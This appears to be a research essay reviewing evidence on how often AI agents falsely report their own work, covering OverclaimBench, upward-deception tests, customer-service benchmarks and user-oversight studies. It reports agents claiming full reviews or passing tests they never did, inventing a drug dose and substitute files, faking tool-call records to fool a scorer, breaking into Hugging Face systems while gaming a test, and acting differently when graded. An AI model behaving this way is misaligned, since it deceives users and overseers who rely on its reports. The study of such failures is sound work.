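A user can check an agent's claim about an action against the log of tool calls, which the harness writes. To check "I ran the tests", the user looks for the command that starts the test program and reads its output. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give an example in which the agent reported "All tests pass." The log contained twelve actions, and the only commands among them searched for text inside the test files. In another session, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log ended with commands that only display the state of the files. If the log is complete and the required command is missing, the report is false.

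Logs are much weaker evidence of results than of actions. An entry for an email shows the request and perhaps the mail service's acknowledgment, but not whether the supplier received the message. A task can also fail even though the log shows a long series of successful steps. In *RUIBench*, 87.5% of failed attempts ended with the agent claiming completion. Telling the agent when one of its actions had failed reduced that share only to 81.2%, and automatic retries brought it down to 75.0% without raising the success rate.

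Users also need to know who wrote the log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays screenshots with text describing each step. One participant ordering food read in the logs that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The system writes this text to describe its own steps, so the text is closer to a running report than to an independent record.

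A file comparison marks every line that changed between the old and new versions of the work. It reveals edits the agent didn't mention, as well as any it claimed but never made. It doesn't show which files the agent only read, what commands it ran, what messages it sent, or whether the new lines work. In the session described earlier, the agent added code to create missing database tables, but none of that code ever ran. A comparison would have shown the new code just as the agent reported it, and only a careful reader would have noticed the flaw.

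Running the tests separately, on another machine with a fresh copy of the code, shows whether the current version passes, even if the agent invented its own result or relied on an old one. The user then doesn't need to know what the agent ran. The separate run doesn't show whether the agent told the truth about the earlier one, but most users care more about the code. After the episode with the old test run, Meiklejohn wrote a program that blocks code uploads unless the tests have run since the latest change.

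The tests themselves are the weak point, and the agent may have written some of them. When Meiklejohn's agent redesigned a set of pages for the app, the test run ended with "543 passed, 0 failed" and the screenshots looked fine. On the live site, the banner at the top was a solid black rectangle and the cards on the index page did nothing when clicked. The count was accurate, but tapping the page once would have shown a person a fault that all 543 tests missed.

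An end-state check inspects the database, website or account to see whether it meets conditions set in advance for the finished job. The check doesn't use the agent's report or log, so a plausible account can't affect the result. The browser experiment's developer caught an odd failure this way in separate runs with another model, Llama 3.3 70B. The agent logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked the link, which logged it out. It then reported that the "Login" link on the page showed it had logged in. The check required a visible "Logout" link, so it failed the run.

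This method misses anything that doesn't affect the final state, such as an agent reaching the right result by a forbidden route. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that agents had skipped required policy checks or followed the wrong procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes counted by a customer-service benchmark. Someone also has to be able to state the condition to check, which is simple for a login but difficult for "review these 60 files", where the whole value of the work lies in the reading. People also make mistakes when writing checks. The browser experiment's developer had been taking a figure of 100% as confirmation, then discovered that the analysis script could only print 100% because it never examined the successful runs.

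Any of these records is less reliable if the agent can alter it, which is a reason to prefer a test run on a separate machine to a file in a folder the agent can edit.

The final report still has some use. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how agents report progress during a task, concludes that these progress reports are useful as diagnostic evidence, but that relying on them alone is unsafe when trusted events recorded by the surrounding software can show the same thing. If a report mentions a test run, for example, the user at least knows what to search for in the log.

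Attempts to have a second model check the log have so far given discouraging results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim in a report, then judged 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of those claims and the human reader accepted 36%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Advani asked five models whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and measured how reliably each model rated a falsely reported success as more suspicious than a real one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65.

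According to Advani, the judges took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A statistical program that counts words and phrases did better, at 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, but it was trained on conversations whose real outcomes were known from the database. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may give such messages less weight, but a judge that sees only the transcript can't verify a result that the transcript doesn't contain.

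### How often people look

Records that are easy to check protect users only if somebody consults them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them daily. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, and the researchers deliberately chose heavy users because they expected less experienced people to have a harder time.

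Users do often challenge an agent's work, though. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. The programmers objected to the agent's output, corrected it or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. People who complain this often are clearly checking something, whether the code, the running program or the agent's report.

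In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all of the code that went into the project. Programmers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the rate was higher because the agent's code was better or because the programmers looked at it less closely.

The tools themselves make people less likely to look at the details. Tessl, a company that sells software for managing agents' skills, described an update in which Claude Code stopped listing each file the agent read and showed only the number of files, with the list available through a keyboard shortcut. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, gave the general reasoning that agents now run for hours or days and users "don't want to drown in a sea of log output". He has a point, since people soon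 stop reading a display that shows everything. A count of 12 would even expose a false claim to have read all 60 files, though it would not show which files the agent had skipped.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on how closely people read what they are shown. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

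Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Approving a command is also a different task from auditing a finished report. But the testers had the relevant text on screen when they decided, while a user auditing a report must first think to open a log.

People who do check may still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers told participants beforehand that these checks covered only basic functions. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden error, participants did at least one further check of their own, but they fixed the error in only 28.

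One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily reveal the error. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only general checks like the first two. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in 5 of those they didn't recognize what it meant. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the error, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

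A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. When a hidden error came straight after a task in which the supplied checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the pattern needs a larger study. If it holds, a few true reports may be enough to make a user stop checking the next one.

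The study tested hidden errors rather than false reports, and the tasks were small. A false "I ran the tests" is in one way easier to catch than the refund error, because the user can search for the command without understanding the code. But if the agent falsely says "the billing code is correct", that claim is as hard to catch as the error itself.

Better displays have had limited benefits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new interface for Magentic-UI that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tried it found errors faster, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in an earlier round often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

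Users who aren't programmers have even fewer ways to check an agent's report. *HANSEL* (2026), which proposes a tool for verifying the work of web agents, notes that the full record of an agent's run is the richest evidence available, but that most tools for reading it are for developers debugging agents. A shop owner can open the sent folder to check an agent's claim that it emailed a supplier, but may have no practical way to check its claim that it compared prices on 30 websites.

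None of these studies measures how often users open a transcript to check a final report. Together they suggest that people check often, but tend to look at whatever is in front of them and stop when it looks fine.

### The cheapest check and the default check

The premises therefore support only a weaker conclusion. In most cases, the user can still do the easiest check after delegating, by looking at the log, the sent folder or the tests, which can take seconds. But the user loses a reliable check that happens without a decision to check. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code sees the error without looking for it, while a user who delegates to an agent automatically receives only its report.

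The loss matters even though the remaining checks are quick, because a false "all tests pass" reads the same as a true one, so the user can't tell from the report when to look further. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks and reports half of those failures as success. About one reported success in 39 is then false. If opening the log takes a minute and settles the question, the user spends about 39 minutes for each false report found, which is why a user can sensibly skip the check most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a lawyer who checks every citation, so the problem isn't unique to agents. Whether it makes delegation pointless depends on how much time the agent saves.

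Some users do lose the easiest check. If a user can't see the transcript, because a contractor ran the agent or the product doesn't keep or show one, the only way to test the claim "I read all 60 files" is to ask for the record or do the reading again. The same is true in practice for people who have a transcript but can't interpret it. For these users, the critics' argument holds almost as stated, and a false citation would have been easier to deal with because anyone can look it up.

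For everyone else, the loss depends on how the developer built the tool. The tool could take the number of passing tests from the test program's output and show it beside the agent's final report. It could also rerun the tests after the agent stops and display the result whether or not the agent mentioned it. Either way, users would again see an independent record by default, at least for the claim that the tests pass.

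## How often reports are false, and what they hide

OverclaimBench is the most detailed measurement of how often agents' reports about their own actions are false. Smyth and colleagues had agents review large folders of files and compared each report with the agent's tool records.

### The OverclaimBench reviews

The benchmark has five tasks. In each, the researchers planted one to four serious defects among the files and asked the agent for a one-page brief.

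| Task | Files | Planted defects | One of the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure setup | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect step in a proof |
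| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup that has been failing for weeks while its status shows success |

Before the runs, the researchers checked that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that the model no longer reported the defect once they had repaired it. The prompts did not pressure the agents to appear thorough. Every folder fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of the eight proprietary models, so those agents had room to read everything.

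The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A program worked out which files each agent had touched. The benchmark's rule is lenient, since one line found in no other file is enough for a file to count as touched. If the agent had missed any file, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of touched files and judged whether the agent had claimed a full review, left the gap unmentioned, or admitted it. The researchers collected eight judgments of each report, and all eight agreed for 91.1% of the reports. This agreement shows that the judge was consistent but doesn't prove it was right.

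Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed a full review in 409 of those runs (52.8%) and didn't disclose the gap in another 213 (27.5%), so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. In the remaining 152, the agent admitted that it had not covered everything.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 reported honestly on the same task, saying that it had read 74 proofs line by line and calling 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true but misleading, because compiling a file doesn't show the model its text, and the agent had seen text from only 136 modules.

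In the formula for the value of a reported success, these counts give *p* = 0.679 and *f* = 0.804. If "success" means touching every file, 366 of the 988 runs that disclosed no gap were successes, or 37%. The success rate across all runs was 32%, so a report with no disclosed gap was very weak evidence of a complete review.

The 37% figure is correct only if none of the 366 complete runs disclosed a gap. Smyth and colleagues labeled those runs automatically, without judging what the agents wrote. If some of the agents mentioned a gap, for instance because they had only skimmed certain files, the true share is below 37%. Explicit claims of a full review were at most somewhat better evidence. Even if all 366 complete runs included one, only 47% of these claims were true.

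Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so overclaims were not limited to near misses such as reading 238 of 240 files. The benchmark is also lenient about what counts as touching a file. Agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of all runs, and in 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, they read less than half of those lines. In one run that the benchmark counts as complete, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of the lines.

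The results by model are below. The last column applies the formula to each model separately, with the same assumption about complete runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Explicit overclaims, as a share of incomplete runs | Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | Complete runs, as a share of runs disclosing no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% | 52% |
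| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 83% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 95% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 96% | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 76% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 65% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 67% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 85% | 37% |
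| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 82% | 48% |

Grok-4.6's ranking depends almost entirely on how false reports are defined. It made by far the fewest explicit false claims, but it did not mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews.

The rates also depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large folders and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. The agents may also have recognized that they were being tested. If agents report more honestly when they suspect a test, the rates in ordinary use would be higher.

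### The missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Smyth and colleagues emphasize this comparison. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, more than any other group, so overclaiming did not mark the worst work. Agents that left the gap unmentioned missed 42.0%.

Honesty presumably didn't make the agents worse reviewers. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to detect, so the groups did different mixes of tasks. This difference also affects the ratio of 1.8. Reading the evidence made the clearest difference to whether an agent found a defect. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and 1.8% of those for which they hadn't.

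A false claim of coverage is harmful because it gives the user no warning that something may have been missed. In two runs of the infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 missed the disabled fraud alarm, the only planted defect. In one run, it never opened 22 of the 100 files, including the file that defined the alarm, but reported that it had read all 100 in full. In the other, it reported that it had read some parts in full and only searched others, including the monitoring files, where the alarm was. The second report therefore gave its reader a reason to check those files.

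Across the benchmark, agents missed 1,702 defects, counting each run separately. Of these, 993 (58%) were in runs with misleading reports, and 367 were in runs where the agent admitted its review was incomplete. The other 342 were in runs where the agent touched every file, so a user can miss a serious problem even when the agent's claim of coverage is true.

Some of these misses may happen because a model recognizes a familiar argument and doesn't check the version on the page. The researchers gave a model one of the faulty proofs on its own and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, then wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one. OverclaimBench would not count such a statement as an overclaim, because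 the agent did open the file.

### Reviews by subagents

A natural remedy is to divide the reading among several agents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. They told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents in half of the runs, and to do everything itself in the other half.

Telling agents to delegate instead of working alone reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 out of 600 to 195, and raised the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This increase came from the Claude models, as more than nine out of ten of the GPT models' incomplete reviews were misleading under either instruction.

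Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. That is true of the incomplete reviews, but a user who doesn't know which reviews are incomplete is better off with delegation. Delegation reduced misleading reports from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because far fewer reviews had a gap to report. On the same assumption as before, a report that disclosed no gap came from a complete review 69% of the time with delegation and 48% without it. The rise in the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews is hard to interpret, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones and those left over may have come from different tasks. Claude Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews with delegation, and five of them had misleading reports.

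### Tasks that agents cannot complete

The agents in OverclaimBench could have done everything the user asked, but those in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) faced a broken tool or a missing source that blocked the requested route. "Upward deception" is a term from research on organizations for subordinates hiding bad news from their superiors. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks, 40 for each of five kinds of obstacle, and had GPT-5 judge the answers.

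| Obstacle | Behavior counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading files don't work | Answers without reporting the failure | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answers without saying so | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
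| There is no download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-v3.1) |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report the failed download | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (a version of DeepSeek-v3.1) |

In one case, the agent looked for a dose of the drug Xarelto in a file and logged "Dose found: None", but then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the file they were asked to download did not exist, all models except GPT-5 wrote their own and passed it off as the original in 25% to 70% of runs. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but labeled it as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest.

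Because no agent could do the task as asked, these percentages estimate only *f*, not how often agents meet such obstacles in ordinary work. They also vary a good deal with the prompt. The researchers told three models with high rates not to guess and to report any problem. On the tasks with broken reading tools or unhelpful files, the rates fell from 64% to 25%, 83% to 50% and 78% to 30%. Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, also lowered the rates. All 11 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

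An obstacle can also mislead the agent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on altered websites. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online purchase, received a forged success message, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of runs on altered sites, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those declarations were wrong. These error rates are shares of declared completions, so they don't estimate *f*, which is a share of failures.

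### Customer service and real coding work

The rate of false reports depends heavily on the denominator. In Advani's 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents falsely reported success in 616, or 6%. They failed in 1,730 conversations, so they falsely reported success in 36% of their failures, which is the rate a researcher needs to study whether agents admit failure. If the agents also reported all their real successes, about 7% of their reports of success were false, which is the rate a company needs when deciding whether it can trust a closed case.

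Advani identified false successes by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been processed". People who read 200 of these messages agreed with the automatic label 91.5% of the time. The method left 361 failures unclassified because their closing messages matched the patterns for both success and failure, or for neither. If all of those were false successes, the error rate among reported successes would rise from 7% to about 11%.

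Advani's 75.8% figure comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps. It covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded success or failure, and only the two agent designs that ever recorded failure. Advani excluded 3,120 runs with no recorded status. The models include GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3, which are far behind current ones. The figure is good evidence that false reports occur outside conversation, where there is no closing message to misread, but it is not good evidence of how common they are now.

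False reports are harder to measure in real work, because nobody has fixed the correct outcome in advance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used developers' complaints instead. They collected 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 public projects and had GPT-5.4 find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The model then reviewed these candidates and discarded nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

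Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a claim that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not. This is a share of visible complaints, not of all reports or sessions, so it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed and those that developers fixed without complaining. The figure shows that developers catch and object to a good many false reports, but it can't show how often agents make them.

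Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring how often real reports contain false claims. They drew 435 work reports at random from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and checked each report's claims against the records that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%, and three or more in 57. As in OverclaimBench, a false claim counted even if no user had complained about it. Yang and colleagues describe the figure as a result for their sample rather than an estimate for all of SWE-chat, which consists of logs that developers chose to publish.

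Their category is also broader than misreporting. They studied 339 claims from separate cases in which a user had objected and the agent had conceded. Overstated success made up 69.3% of these claims, and wrong statements about which actions the agent had taken, such as "I ran the tests", made up only 3.8%. Another 12.4% were faulty technical explanations, such as a wrong rule about how a tool behaves, and many of these would count as ordinary hallucinations. If the random sample has a similar mixture, fewer than 37% of its reports contained a misreport in the strict sense.

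Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In one case, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user had asked for was still missing. In another, the agent called a live service "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A log would have shown that the tests, the upload and the health check took place, but to discover the error, the user had to know which copy or version each record referred to.

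Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and running time. Half of the cases took less than six minutes, so a few long disputes raised the average. Some of this time went to finishing work the agent had left undone, so a truthful report would not have saved all of it.

Yang and colleagues also give some reason to expect automatic checks to work better than they did in earlier studies. They asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the random sample, and it caught 59.7% of those that the human annotators had marked. When they gave the same model a procedure based on their categories, it caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. They caution that the annotations and the detector may share some errors. Still, the result suggests a second model can compare a report with a log fairly well if it is told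 which mismatches to look for.

### Developers' own scores

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the OverclaimBench tests. Some of the evidence about these models comes from the developers' system cards, which describe the tests of a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic.

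According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a secondhand account, the card for Fable 5 describes the model behaving differently when it detects that it is being graded. A developer's test could therefore make the model's reports look more or less reliable than they are in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping test-like wording out of their prompts.

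The published results for later models are hard to compare with OverclaimBench. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. The agents in OverclaimBench had no such instructions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated alignment tests but slightly worse than Opus 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6-sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Those flags cover misaligned behavior in general, so they can't be turned into a rate of false reports.

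OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who was not encouraged by the fall in specific kinds of misbehavior from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to about zero in Astra. Any such drop calls for caution, partly because a developer may train away the behavior that a particular test detects without changing what the model does elsewhere.

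### Whether better models misreport less

Factual hallucination may become rarer as models improve. False reports could too, either because agents fail less often or because they admit more of their failures. The evidence is better for the first of these. In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6-sol touched every file in 41% of runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 22%. Sol therefore gave misleading reports in fewer of its runs overall, 56% compared with 75% for luna. But when a review was incomplete, the two gave misleading reports at almost the same rate, 95% for sol and 96% for luna.

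Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports among incomplete reviews, in either the Claude or the GPT family. Claude Opus 5 was the most candid of the proprietary models, though it is not more capable overall than Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. In the conversations Advani studied, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reported 79% of its failures as successes, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action must have worked rather than check whether it had.

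*AutoBuddy* (2026) tested agents that look for tasks in a simulated workplace and then carry them out. Small models were the most likely to claim completion without acting. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 27.5% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the next highest, in 14.8%. These are shares of all attempts, so they don't show whether the other models admitted more of their failures or had fewer to admit. GPT-6.1-sol found nearly every task but ranked only seventh overall because it was cautious and declined to finish many of them.

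Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of developers' complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of complaints fell over the same period, so misreports may have become a larger part of a shrinking total. The increase was not statistically significant when code-editor and command-line sessions were analyzed separately, so some of it may reflect a shift toward command-line agents, for which the share was higher. The researchers could not compare models, because one of their collections doesn't record the model used and nearly all the responses in the other come from Claude.

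These studies also don't support a ranking of companies. Each proprietary model in OverclaimBench ran in its maker's own program, with its own tools and standing instructions, so differences between Claude and GPT may partly come from Claude Code and Codex. The four open-weight models shared one program, so they are easier to compare with one another, but two of them ran through several hosting companies whose results differed.

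The data are weakest on whether misreports are falling more slowly than factual hallucinations. None of these studies tracked both across several generations of the same models, and developers' hallucination scores can also be hard to interpret. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that OpenAI's card for Astra contains "barely any details" about its hallucination test, not even the number of questions. A fair comparison would test successive models on the same factual questions and the same long tasks, and would measure separately how often each model failed and how often it reported the failure.

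## Whether the two failures have the same cause

If misreports and factual hallucinations have the same cause, a training method that reduces one should also reduce the other. If their causes differ, a model could become reliable about chemistry and still claim to have read files it never opened. Researchers have offered three main explanations for misreports, and each predicts a different pattern.

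| Explanation | Where misreports should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| The model fills a gap with plausible text | Wherever it lacks information, whether or not the claim makes it look good | Supplying the missing information |
| Training rewarded reports that looked successful | On hard or tedious work that graders could not easily check, and mostly in the direction of success | Graders that see the tool records, and rewards for admitting failure |
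| Nothing told the agent that a step had failed | After silent failures, and rarely after error messages | Clear error messages |

A false report can have more than one cause. An agent might miss a failed step because no error appeared, then write the usual sentence about passing tests, which it is more likely to write because training rewarded such sentences.

### Plausible text in place of missing information

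The usual explanation of hallucination starts with how a language model learns. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, so it learns what usually comes next even where it lacks the particular fact. Asked about an obscure software library, it can produce a function name that resembles the real ones. The same process could lead an agent to misreport its actions. Programmers often follow a description of a bug fix with a sentence saying that the tests pass, so a model might write that sentence too, even if the transcript doesn't show them passing.

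Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, April 2025) was an early study of such claims. It used conversations that people and automated testers had with OpenAI's o3 before its release. The model could not run code, but it often said that it had. When users questioned the results, it added more false details. In some conversations it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

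The researchers had no access to o3's training, so they could only offer hypotheses. They suggested that ordinary hallucination played a part and that o3's training on reasoning tasks may have made it worse. Another hypothesis was that o3 loses information between turns, because the software discards the private reasoning it writes before each answer. If the user then asks how it got a number, the model has the number but not the steps that led to it. It can admit this or invent a method. An invented method is a false claim about the model's own actions, but missing information causes it, just as it causes an invented citation. Discarded reasoning can't explain a false "I ran this in Python" in the model's first answer, when the reasoning was still available.

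Some of o3's false claims also had no obvious benefit. The model told one user that it had spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. Few people would believe this, and believing it would hardly make a user more satisfied. A person given the same documents might truthfully say it, so the model may have been producing what a human worker would say. Alternatively, training could have rewarded even this claim. If another model graded o3's answers against a list of criteria, an account of long, careful reading might have raised the score. The Replit agent's false statement that it had destroyed all versions of the database is harder to explain by a reward for apparent success, because the statement made the agent look worse.

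But missing information can't be the whole explanation. An agent that writes "all tests pass" below output showing three failures has the correct information in its prompt. The agent that opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading them all also had the correct information, since its own tool calls showed what it had opened.

### Training that rewards apparent success

After the first stage of training, developers have the model attempt tasks, and a program, a person or another model grades the attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes behavior that earns high grades more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing description of it, the description earns the same grade and is easier to produce.

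In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this is the main cause of misreports. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects and found that they often skipped parts of the work and then described it as finished. The skipped parts were typically harder, and a program could not easily check them. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on such tasks rewarded the models for leaving out whatever might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission.

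In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote new asynchronous functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

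Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a term that doesn't imply a plan to deceive. Greenblatt suspects the cause is a jumble of tendencies that happened to score well in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning, rather than a single coherent goal. Opus 4.5 also tended to say it had finished just before its context window filled up. That would make sense if its training had cut off long runs and scored them as failures, but Greenblatt could only infer this from the outside.

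The essay describes one person's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced, on tasks chosen partly for their difficulty. Greenblatt acknowledges that many of the examples could reflect a lack of ability, and that the proposed causes are guesses. The pattern of omissions is still informative, because models that had merely lost track of their instructions should have skipped easy parts about as often as hard ones.

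OpenAI, which could inspect o3's training, gave a similar explanation in 2025. According to Smyth and colleagues, it attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in most of their incomplete file reviews. Nobody ran the same test on a version without the training, so the training may still have had an effect. It may have worked for impossible tasks without carrying over to tasks that are merely long.

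Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways training could go wrong. In specification gaming, the grader can't tell a false report from a true one, so false reports earn rewards during training. In goal misgeneralization, false reports may never occur during training. Suppose every training task is easy enough that the model always does the work before reporting it. A model that has learned "do the work" then behaves like one that has learned "say the work is done", and the two behave differently only on harder tasks. A grader with access to the tool records would address the first problem. Fixing the second would also require training tasks hard enough that models sometimes fail to finish them. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether either process causes overclaiming.

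There is direct evidence that some models take the grader into account. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models, saved partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to game a security test. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with the transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Gap-filling does not explain well why an agent would fake a record it expects a scorer to read. However, these agents were cheating on a test, so their behavior is weaker evidence of why an agent falsely tells an ordinary user that it read 60 files.

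### The same incentive to guess at facts

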